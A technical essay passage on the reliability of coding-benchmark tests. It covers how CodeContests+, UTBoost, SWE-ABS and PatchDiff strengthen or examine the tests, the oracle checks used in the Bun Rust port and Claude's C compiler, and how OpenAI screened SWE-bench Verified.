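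Wang and colleagues addressed this by having a language model write two programs for each problem. The first, a generator, produces test inputs, including ones too large for a model to write out directly, such as a network with a million points. These large inputs catch programs that are too slow. The second, a validator, checks that each input obeys every rule in the problem statement. When an input breaks a rule, the validator returns an error to the model, which corrects the generator. If the model overlooks a rule while writing the validator, nothing in the system catches the omission.

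CodeContests+ measured the improvement by running the old and new tests on 1.72 million submissions from real contestants, each already labeled as passing or failing. The new tests' results matched the labels much more often, especially for correct submissions, which the old tests had often rejected. The improvement didn't come from having more tests, since CodeContests has an average of 101 per problem and the ready-made versions of CodeContests+ have between 25 and 98. The labels are also based on tests, because they come from contest judging. They are probably much better than most, but a wrong program that passed the contest's own tests is still labeled correct.

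#### Problems with many right answers

Comparing a program's output with a stored answer can reject a correct program when a problem has several right answers. If task C depends on A and B, the orders ABC and BAC are both valid, but a stored answer can hold only one. Contest sites handle such problems with a program called a checker or special judge. For the ordering problem, the checker would confirm that every task appears exactly once and after every task it depends on.

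*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) avoids the difficulty by leaving out every problem that needs a special judge, since comparison with a stored output would have given inconsistent verdicts. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but restricts them to problems with a single right answer. Wang and colleagues wrote checkers instead. *AutoCode* (2025) also writes checkers and adds interactors, programs that exchange several messages with a contestant's program before giving a verdict. Interactors are necessary for problems in which the contestant's program has to send queries, for example to guess a hidden number.

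Checkers can also contain errors. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that searches for inputs on which contest solutions fail. Its test set consists of 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, half of which need a special judge. Before measuring anything on that half, its developers had to refine the checkers because weaknesses in the existing ones were producing false verdicts. They also used a refined validator to remove invalid inputs. CodeContests+ was built to correct invalid tests, but a year later it still contained some errors of the same kind.

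*AetherCode* (2025) relies more on people. Its developers collected wrong solutions and recruited 67 experienced contestants to write tests that would make them fail. A review team, whose members had each won at least three ICPC gold medals, then audited the tests for every problem. An automated version of this method, choosing tests by the wrong programs they catch, worked well in the reduction of HumanEval+. Using experts is expensive, and the method depends on having a good collection of wrong programs.

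*VeriContest* (2026) takes its expected outputs from a program with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification, so the outputs are correct if the specification is. VeriContest averages 246.4 tests per problem, and together the tests run 99.6% of the lines in the proven programs. It also includes deliberately wrong outputs for grading specifications that AI systems write.

### Strengthening the tests for software repairs

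Adding tests to SWE-bench is harder than adding them to HumanEval. A HumanEval problem is one function, so a tester can produce new inputs mechanically. A SWE-bench task requires a change to a large program, so a new test has to set up the right objects, call the right parts of the code and check for the correct result. In the two main attempts, language models write such tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

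In the earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the issue, the codebase and the developer's original tests. The model first identified where in the project new tests belonged, then wrote them. The graders ran the new tests on the reference patch and on AI systems' patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever an AI system's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the authors read the tests and the patches to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

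One task concerned seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue asked for its curve-fitting function to handle missing values in the two inputs, *x* and *y*. The developer's test had values missing from both. An AI system's patch removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if the inputs differed in length. The patch works when each input is missing the same number of values, but a user with values missing only from *x* still gets an error. UTBoost added a test for that case. Here the issue itself supports the new test, since it asks for the function to handle missing data.

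Yu, Zhu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. AI systems had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests. The researchers also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading program that could produce wrong labels even when the tests were adequate. The program determines which tests passed by reading a log, and it misread some entries, for example when a test's name and result were on different lines. As a result, it had wrongly marked 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified as passing.

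The second attempt was much more aggressive. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 and tried to break the existing tests in two stages. (Boxi Yu is the first author of both papers.)

The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the developer's tests and the reference patch, and writes more tests. It is then prompted to loosen any test too closely tied to the reference patch. For example, one new test for the astronomy library astropy required the exact text of an error message. The loosened version checks only that the message contains certain words and the relevant column names. A separate program then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the patch or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

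The second stage looks for wrong behaviour that the tests run but don't detect. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the reference patch per task that are wrong but still pass the developer's tests. A majority vote of three separate model judgments decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. In another astropy task, the issue said that a file reader should accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests covered only the first two.

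Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on patches from the 30 highest-scoring AI systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. These failures were spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20% because 83 of its 394 passing patches failed, and it dropped to fifth place. On average, scores fell by 14.56 percentage points.

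The tests that GPT-5 wrote at the start, the simplest part of the method, lowered scores by 10.34 points on average and accounted for most of the effect. Coverage was again a weak guide to what those tests missed, since adding tests for unexecuted code increased the drop only to 11.30 points. The mutants then increased it to 14.56.

A benchmark with low scores can still have weak tests. The best system then scored 45.89% on SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, SWE-ABS lowered scores by 16.46 points on average and rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of them (64.7%). That percentage isn't directly comparable with the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified, because the sample included only tasks that some system had passed, while the 500 Verified tasks may include some that no system had solved.

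### Why UTBoost has two different counts

*UTBoost* reports 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, but *SWE-ABS* reports that the same method found only 10. The numbers differ because the two papers count differently and use different patches.

| | UTBoost, as first reported | UTBoost, as counted in SWE-ABS | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 45, from December 2024 | Top 30 at the end of 2025 | Top 30 at the end of 2025 |
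| Tasks counted | 26 | 10 | 251 |
| Passing patches rejected | 92 of 584 | 105 of 11,041 | 2,184 of 11,041 |

*SWE-ABS* counts a task as strengthened only if at least one patch in its own collection passes the old tests and fails the new ones. A new test that caught several patches a year earlier therefore adds nothing to the count if it catches none in that collection. The 2025 systems were much better than those on the 2024 leaderboard, where the best score was 55%, and had probably stopped making some of the mistakes that UTBoost's tests detect. This is the most likely reason for the gap, though neither paper says so.

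The percentages also have different denominators. The 15.7% in UTBoost is a share of the patches for the 26 tasks already known to have inadequate tests, while the 19.78% in SWE-ABS is a share of the passing patches for all tasks. Across all tasks, UTBoost's tests reject less than 1% of passing patches. SWE-ABS is clearly stricter, but its claim to strengthen 25 times as many tasks depends on comparing 251 with 10, and the 251 would change if the patches came from a different group of systems.

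### Whether a patch that fails the new tests is wrong

Yu and colleagues describe the 2,184 rejected patches as semantically incorrect, meaning that they do the wrong thing. Each patch failed a model-written test, but this supports their description only if someone establishes that the test's requirement is fair.

The main safeguard, requiring the reference patch to pass every new test, mostly keeps the reference patch from being marked wrong. If a new test fails on the reference patch, GPT-5's instructions are to "adjust the inputs or expected outputs" until it passes. So whatever the reference patch does counts as correct, including things its author did by accident or out of habit. UTBoost's model wrote its tests without access to the reference patch, which makes it less likely to copy such details, and two people reviewed the disagreements afterward.

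Contest problems offer better protection against overly strict tests, because a site may have thousands of accepted solutions written in different ways. Li and colleagues could check each new test against 30 of them. A SWE-bench task comes with only one reference patch. SWE-ABS tries to make up for this with mutants that behave the same as the reference. If the tests reject one, GPT-5 loosens them. But the model that writes the mutants is told to write wrong patches, so it produces a valid alternative only by mistake. The paper's example differs from the reference patch only by a missing comment, so it runs the same code and could never reveal that a test is too strict.

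#### The integer password in django-10973

Yu, Cao and colleagues open their paper with a task from Django, a framework for building websites. As they summarize it, the issue asked developers to change how Django starts the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. Django should use a Python function called `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. The reference patch contains this line:

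```
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

One AI system's patch has this instead:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The difference is `str()`, which converts a value to text. Environment variables have to be text. If the password is already text, as in the developer's test, both lines do the same thing. If it is a number, such as 123456 without quotation marks, the first line converts it and the second causes an error. The strengthened tests include a numeric password, and 25 patches that passed the original tests fail them.

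One could reasonably call those patches wrong. A password can be all digits, someone could easily forget the quotation marks around it, and the developer evidently thought the conversion worth including. A careful reviewer might well ask for it.

But the issue, at least as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Environment variables have to be text, but either Django or its users could do the converting. Django can reasonably expect users to enter a password as text, and let the code fail with an error if they don't. The developer's own tests don't require numbers to work either. An AI system that had read everything available to it could write the second line and reasonably believe it had done what was asked.

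The task was a refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, so whether the 25 patches are incorrect could depend on whether numeric passwords worked before the change. If they did, a patch that breaks them is wrong whatever the issue says. If they already caused an error, the 25 patches preserved the existing behavior, and the reference patch added a small improvement that nobody had requested. The paper doesn't report which is true, so the new test shows that the reference patch handles numeric passwords and the other 25 don't, which isn't enough evidence to call the 25 incorrect.

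Other rejections are much harder to dispute. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, one system's patch turned the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is wrong under any reading of the issue because it isn't valid Python.

#### SWE-ABS's own check for false rejections

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the strengthened tests for all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks (10.6%), they found tests that required something peculiar to the reference patch. One was in pytest, a tool for running tests, which crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue didn't mention length, but a new test rejected patches that fixed the crash and displayed longer text. The researchers corrected all 53 tasks' tests, and the headline results come from the corrected versions.

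The 10.6% that the paper calls a false-negative rate is the share of tasks that had at least one over-strict test before the corrections, not the share of valid patches that the tests rejected. We can't calculate *F*, the number of valid patches among the 2,184, from it.

A more cautious estimate leaves out all 53 tasks whose tests needed correcting. The strengthened tests then reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041, including at least one patch in each of 206 tasks. By subtraction, the other 501 rejections come from the 53 tasks and remain after the corrections. That is about 9.5 rejections per task, compared with 3.8 for the other tasks. The 53 tasks may be harder to get right, but their corrected tests may also still be too strict, in which case some of the 501 rejections belong in *F*.

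The authors also sorted 100 rejected patches by what was wrong with them. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories such as type mismatches. No category was for patches that turned out to be valid, so this exercise doesn't measure *F* either.

Even 15.2% is therefore not a firm minimum, because the paper treats the django-10973 rejections as correct and there may be others like them. Still, *F* would have to be very large to account for most of the 1,683, and cases like Sphinx and seaborn show that the original tests accept some plainly wrong patches. Patches that pass the strengthened tests may be wrong too, so *M* could offset some or all of the false rejections.

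## Comparing programs with a reference implementation

HumanEval+ takes its expected outputs from a rewritten solution, and SWE-ABS keeps a new test only if the developer's patch passes it. Both therefore use a trusted program as the standard for correctness. A program that matches the reference on the tested inputs also reproduces any errors the reference makes on them and any arbitrary choices its author made about how to handle them.

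To put this more exactly, let $P(x)$ be the tested program's output on input $x$, let $R(x)$ be the reference's output, and let $S(x)$ be the set of outputs that the specification allows. Agreement on a set of test inputs $T$ means that

$$P(x)=R(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in T$$

and correctness means that

$$P(x)\in S(x)\quad\text{for every permitted input } x.$$

An incorrect program can match the reference on every input in $T$ if it fails only on inputs outside $T$, or if it repeats a mistake in the reference. A correct program can differ from the reference if the reference is wrong, or if $S(x)$ contains several outputs and the two programs return different ones. Contest sites avoid the last problem with checkers, which accept any output in $S(x)$, but checkers are rarely available for repairs to large programs.

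### Mistakes in HumanEval's own solutions

Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, which affected 11% of the problems. They ran the old solutions and their rewritten ones on the same inputs and investigated the differences. Ten defects were logic errors, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three made solutions too slow for inputs of reasonable size. This comparison would have missed any mistake shared by an old solution and its replacement, so there may be more than 18 defects.

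Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution returns False whenever this condition is true:

```
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition is supposed to apply only to April, June, September and November. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, much as arithmetic does multiplication before addition, so it reads the line like this:

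```
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or (day > 30)
```

Now any day above 30 makes the condition true, whatever the month. The function returns False for 12-31-1999 and for the 31st of the other six months that have one. Brackets around the two day conditions would fix it: `month in [4,6,9,11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)`.

No test in the original HumanEval exposed this mistake, so both a correct function and one with the same missing brackets passed. If Liu and colleagues had used the old solution to compute answers for their new tests, a test on 12-31-1999 would have rejected every correct function and accepted those with the same mistake.

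### How PatchDiff finds differences between patches

When two solutions disagreed, Liu and colleagues still had to work out which was wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) applied the same approach to software repairs. (This Wang is not the first author of CodeContests+.) The study covered 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three AI systems: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

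Wang and colleagues began with existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request edited, so they ran all of each project's test files, once with the AI system's patch and once with the reference patch. They looked for tests that only the reference passed, reran those 20 times on the reference to remove unstable ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for spaces at the ends of lines. On this fuller check, 68 of the accepted patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in a way that was incompatible with Django's existing decoding function. This evidence is fairly strong because the developers wrote these tests for their own use.

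Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences that no developer's test covers. It works as follows:

1. *Skip identical patches.* If the two patches differ only in comments, PatchDiff leaves them out.
2. *Trace the calls.* PatchDiff runs the project's tests on both patched versions and records each chain of function calls that starts in a test and ends in a function that a patch changed. The first function in the chain that isn't part of the tests becomes a target. Developers call these functions directly in their tests, so they usually have definite expectations of them.
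3. *Choose the closest targets.* It keeps at most ten, preferring those with the fewest calls between the target and the changed code.
4. *Write tests.* For each target, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches, the relevant code and an example call chain from each version. It has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and it makes ten attempts. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it so that it passes with the reference.
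5. *Filter the tests.* PatchDiff discards tests that directly call code other than the targets. It then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The final filter is less strict than it sounds. A test that randomly fails 5% of the time, regardless of the patch, has about a 46% chance of passing all 20 runs with one patch and failing at least once with the other. Tests that unstable are probably uncommon, but requiring repeated failures would have removed most of them.

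| AI system | Accepted patches | Failed the full developer tests | Behaved differently from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The last two columns share 45 patches, so PatchDiff found differences in 215 patches that had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56 of them. However, both generators often failed to produce any tests for these projects, so this result is weak evidence of how well their tests would have worked.

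### What the differences turned out to mean

One of the differences came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy lets users switch off automatic evaluation, so that 1 + 1 does not become 2. A user reported in issue sympy-22714 that creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary.

SymPy checks each coordinate with the function `im`, which returns a number's imaginary part. With evaluation on, `im` returns 0 for a real number, and Python treats 0 as false. With evaluation off, it returns something that Python treats as true whatever the number is. The developer's patch replaces `im(a)`, where `a` is a coordinate, with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch keeps the faulty check but puts it under `if evaluate:`,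 so SymPy skips it when evaluation is off.

Both patches stop the error that the user reported, and both pass SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with a coordinate of *i*, the square root of −1, with evaluation off. The reference patch correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates an invalid point. This difference is easy to judge because SymPy already rejected imaginary coordinates and the user hadn't asked for that to change.

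Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 divergent patches. The first author judged each one against the issue, the code and the tests, and discussed unclear cases with a second author.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) | 11 broke something that had worked, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, 2 contained plain coding errors |
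| Correct | 4 (5.2%) | In 2 the reference had made a change unrelated to the issue, in 2 the test used an input the program never had to handle |
| Undecidable | 51 (66.2%) | The issue did not specify the behaviour in which the patches differed |

The SymPy patch is among the 11 that broke something. In 21 of the 77 cases, the AI system's patch differed from the developer's because it added something, and in only four because it left something out. The additions were often attempts to handle more situations than the developer's patch did, which can make a program sturdier or introduce new faults. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of these additions.

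#### The 51 undecidable patches

A task from Matplotlib, a charting library, is typical of the 51. The issue, matplotlib-25311, reported that pickling a figure (saving it to a file to load later) failed because the figure held a link to its canvas, the part of the program that draws it, and Python cannot pickle a canvas. CodeStory's patch removes the link before saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle this. The developer's patch looks up the canvas whenever something needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading.

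A user who loads a figure and then accesses its canvas would prefer the developer's version. But the only request in the issue was for saving to work, and Wang and colleagues could find nothing specifying whether the canvas had to be preserved. They therefore couldn't determine whether CodeStory's patch was correct. SWE-bench has no category for such cases, since it counts every patch as either solving the task or not.

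Of the 26 patches that the specification clearly showed to be right or wrong, 22 were wrong. That proportion can't be assumed to hold for the other 51, because the specification had, as far as anyone could tell, no requirement for them to satisfy or violate. A difference from the reference is a good reason to look at a patch more closely, but in two thirds of this sample, looking more closely didn't establish whether the patch was correct.

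The project's maintainers could probably settle some of the undecidable cases if asked, but they might never have thought about others.

### Why 11% here and 20% with strengthened tests

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong. They assume that the share of wrong patches in their sample, 22 in 77, holds for all 260 divergent patches. They then add the 23 patches that failed the developers' full tests but in which PatchDiff had found no difference:

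$$\frac{260\times\frac{22}{77}+23}{877}\approx 11\%$$

With a sample of 77, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 9% to 14%. The calculation also counts all 51 undecidable patches as not wrong. If they were all wrong, it would give 31%. It also leaves out wrong patches that passed the developers' tests and in which PatchDiff found no difference. There are probably some, since GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even then.

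These errors inflate the three systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 6.4 according to its body. The formula implies about 97 wrong patches among the 1,500 attempts (500 tasks for each system), or 6.5 points, so the 6.4 figure is closer to the paper's data.

SWE-ABS rejected nearly 20% of accepted patches. This figure differs from Wang and colleagues' probably mainly because the studies define errors differently. Wang and colleagues called a patch wrong only if it broke the developers' tests or a person was certain it was faulty. SWE-ABS rejects a patch if it fails a test that the reference passes. It therefore counts patches like the 25 for django-10973 as wrong, though Wang and colleagues might have classed them as undecidable. If Wang and colleagues had counted every difference from the reference as an error, their figure would have been 32%.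 The studies also graded different patches, and GPT-5 is likely to write more thorough tests than GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The undecidable patches have no specification for the behaviour in question. This is usually less of a problem for a rewrite, because its specification is roughly "do what the old program does". The reference is an entire program that people already use, often with its own large test suite.

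*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated more than half a million lines of code into Rust in 11 days. Bun is a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. That version suffered from crashes and memory leaks (memory that a program takes and never releases). Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

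Sumner's main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run on Bun itself, so they work the same way whichever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite's 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Two more instances of Claude, instructed to look for faults, reviewed the translated code. Sumner merged the Rust version on May 14, 2026, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He says that the team did not skip or delete any tests, and that he confirmed the tests were actually running.

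The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version had an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. Evaluating that condition also added a file to the list that Bun's development server keeps up to date. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is removed from the release version of a program along with everything inside it, so the file was never added and live updating broke for some projects. Tests run on the debug version could not have caught the fault, because the code worked there.

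Another regression involved a bug in the original. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, and the port contained a placeholder value that cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Reaching the new limit also triggered an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code, so a reviewer who checked only that the two versions matched would have missed it.

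Matching the old program too closely can also be a mistake. One existing test gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and required Bun to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needs less working memory for such files, so it read the file and failed the test. No tests were deleted, so either the test or the program had to change. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and every fix would have counted as an error if the old program's behaviour had been the only standard.

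Nearly all of this comes from Sumner, who ran the project and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. He describes several of the regressions in detail, but the count of 19 includes only those found by July. Outsiders have confirmed smaller parts of his account. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun v1.4.0, a version not yet on general release. Prisma, which runs its customers' applications on Bun, reports that the old version leaked memory when compared with the new one on the same script. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who said the Rust version handled the company's problem cases "perfectly".

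The first stable release followed on August 20. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), also compares Bun with a second reference, Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. Bun is meant to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, so the team runs Node's tests on it. Bun passes 403 of the 415 tests for Node's web-server module but only 22 of the 110 for its inspector, a debugging tool. Tests from another project can catch mistakes that the Zig and Rust versions share, which comparing the two versions would miss.

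It is hard to say how many more porting errors have been found since. Jarred Sumner's release notes list 202 fixed issues in *Bun v1.4.1* (September 4, 2026) and 166 in *Bun v1.4.3* (October 10, 2026), but an issue can be much older than the rewrite. Piirainen, a disappointed user, complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about missed release dates and a backlog of more than 5,000 proposed changes. These are reasons to worry about how the team manages the code, but they are not evidence that the port behaves wrongly.

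### Checking a new C compiler against GCC

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude write a C compiler from scratch. He checked it mainly by running existing compiler test suites and having it build real programs. For the largest of these programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), he used GCC, a long-established compiler, as the oracle.

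Two correct compilers can turn the same program into very different machine instructions, so comparing the instructions would be pointless. What should match is how the finished programs behave. But the kernel is one huge program, and when it failed, all 16 instances chased the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was to mix the two compilers:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
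2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't work, compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, until the faulty ones stand out.

If one file in 1,000 is causing the failure, halving the set of candidate files each time finds it in ten rounds. The search can fail when two files work separately but not together, because each half may pass the test if it contains only one of them. Carlini ran into such pairs and had to run a different search to find them. The test can also miss errors, since a kernel can start up and seem to work while containing badly compiled code that has not run yet.

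Carlini reports that the finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most suites and can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. He also reports that it needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, that its own assembler and linker (the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program) are unreliable, and that it produces slow code. He warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". The blog post *CCC vs GCC* reports a kernel build that failed at the linking stage. It also compares versions of SQLite, a small database, built with each compiler. A set of database operations took 10.3 seconds in the GCC version and more than two hours in the other, a 737-fold difference that comparing outputs alone would not reveal.

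Experts who examined the compiler were impressed, with reservations. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". It was also tested by John Regehr (2026), whose research group develops Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to expose compiler faults. He cites results on GitHub in which Claude's compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, compiling them without reporting an error but changing what they did. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print and uses that as the oracle, but Csmith can't, so testers have to compile its programs with two compilers and compare the results.

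Regehr tested the compiler with YARPGen, shrank each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. Most of the bugs involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between numbers of different sizes. He thought they were the kind of mistake people make when they haven't read the C standard closely. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs produced no errors. The Csmith result is more convincing because Codex had not made its fixes in response to Csmith programs.

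By the 3/*n* rule, 200,000 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.0015%, but only for the kind of programs the tool writes. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a test generator stops finding bugs, even though some remain, because its biases keep it from reaching parts of the compiler. Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM when other methods found many more. Regehr has no doubt that Claude's compiler contains more bugs that neither tool can reach.

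GCC can also be wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith for three years and found that every one sometimes produced wrong code from valid programs without warning. When GCC and a new compiler disagree, the new one is much more likely to be wrong, because GCC has had decades of use and testing. Two correct compilers can also disagree when the C standard leaves a program's behaviour undefined. One of Regehr's shortened test programs had undefined behaviour. Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway and went badly wrong, so Regehr had to throw the work away.

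## Human screening of tasks and their tests

Wang and colleagues could not judge two thirds of the divergent patches they sampled, because the issues did not specify the disputed behaviour. People can avoid such cases by reading each task before any AI system attempts it and discarding those whose tests require more than the description states. OpenAI organized such a screening of SWE-bench in 2024, which produced SWE-bench Verified.

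### How developers screened SWE-bench

OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labeled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test each applicant. The developers did not have to know the projects in advance but had time to study each codebase.

Three developers labeled each task separately on two scales from 0 to 3. One scale rated how much the issue left unclear. The other rated whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. In OpenAI's instructions, the labels on the second scale have roughly these meanings:

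| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tests accept every possible solution |
| 1 | The tests accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | The tests may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

OpenAI treated labels of 2 and 3 as severe. It removed a task if any of the three developers gave a severe label on either scale or reported another major problem in a free-text field.

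The instructions give scikit-learn-14520 as the example of a 3. Its test passes only if the code produces the developers' exact warning about the ignored `copy` setting. A programmer who guessed that the setting should be phased out, and added a warning that it has no effect, would still fail because the wording is different.

OpenAI's example of a good task comes from SymPy. The issue reports that a function crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that the function now gives the right result for that expression, so no correct fix could fail. But a patch that handled this one expression and crashed on similar ones would also pass, and the rating scale gave developers no reason to mark the test down for this. They could report that a test was too easy to pass only in the free-text field. Developers therefore screened mainly for tests that reject correct patches, and many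 tests that accept wrong patches stayed in SWE-bench Verified, as UTBoost, PatchDiff and SWE-ABS later showed.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% had both problems. It then chose 500 of the remaining 539 or so, keeping as many as it could of those the developers expected to take more than an hour and drawing the rest at random.

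GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

### When one objection removes a task

OpenAI itself thought that the filter was probably "overzealous". To see how strict the rule is, suppose that each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and that their mistakes are independent. A sound task survives only if none of the three flags it, so the rule removes

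$$1-(1-0.10)^3 = 27.1\%$$

of the sound tasks. In return, it lets few unfair tasks through. If each developer overlooks 30% of unfair tasks, all three overlook only 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. Requiring more flags before removing a task would reverse the balance:

| Flags needed to remove a task | Sound tasks removed | Unfair tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
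| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Removing a sound task from a benchmark usually does less harm than keeping a flawed one, because it makes the benchmark smaller but doesn't mislabel any program. It can still change what the benchmark measures. The developers estimated that about 377 of the 1,699 tasks would take more than an hour. SWE-bench Verified includes only 45 of these, or roughly 12%, compared with about 37% of the short tasks. Longer repairs involve more decisions, and a test can require a particular choice for each one even if the issue doesn't mention it.

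*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reanalyzes the labels that OpenAI published. All three developers agreed that the description was inadequate for only 61 tasks (3.6%) and that the tests were inadequate for 321 (18.9%). For most of the removed tasks, therefore, at least one developer saw no severe problem of the kind that led to removal. Still, the developers agreed about inadequate tests far more often than chance would predict. If each had flagged 27% of the test suites at random, at least one of the three would have flagged about 61% of them, which matches the actual share, but all three would have agreed on only about 33 tasks.

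Tests seem more likely to be inadequate when the repair is larger. The reference patch averaged 78 lines where everybody agreed that the tests were inadequate, compared with 14 where everybody agreed that they were adequate.

Two of the researchers reread the tasks whose tests had satisfied all three developers and dropped 148 of about 660, mainly because a test required an exact error message that the description never mentioned. If the developers' mistakes were independent, all three should seldom overlook the same defect. But checking error messages is so common in testing that all three may have overlooked the problem. If so, a fourth reader with the same habits would add little.

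### The February 2026 audit

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out how many of the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

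| Problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests that enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

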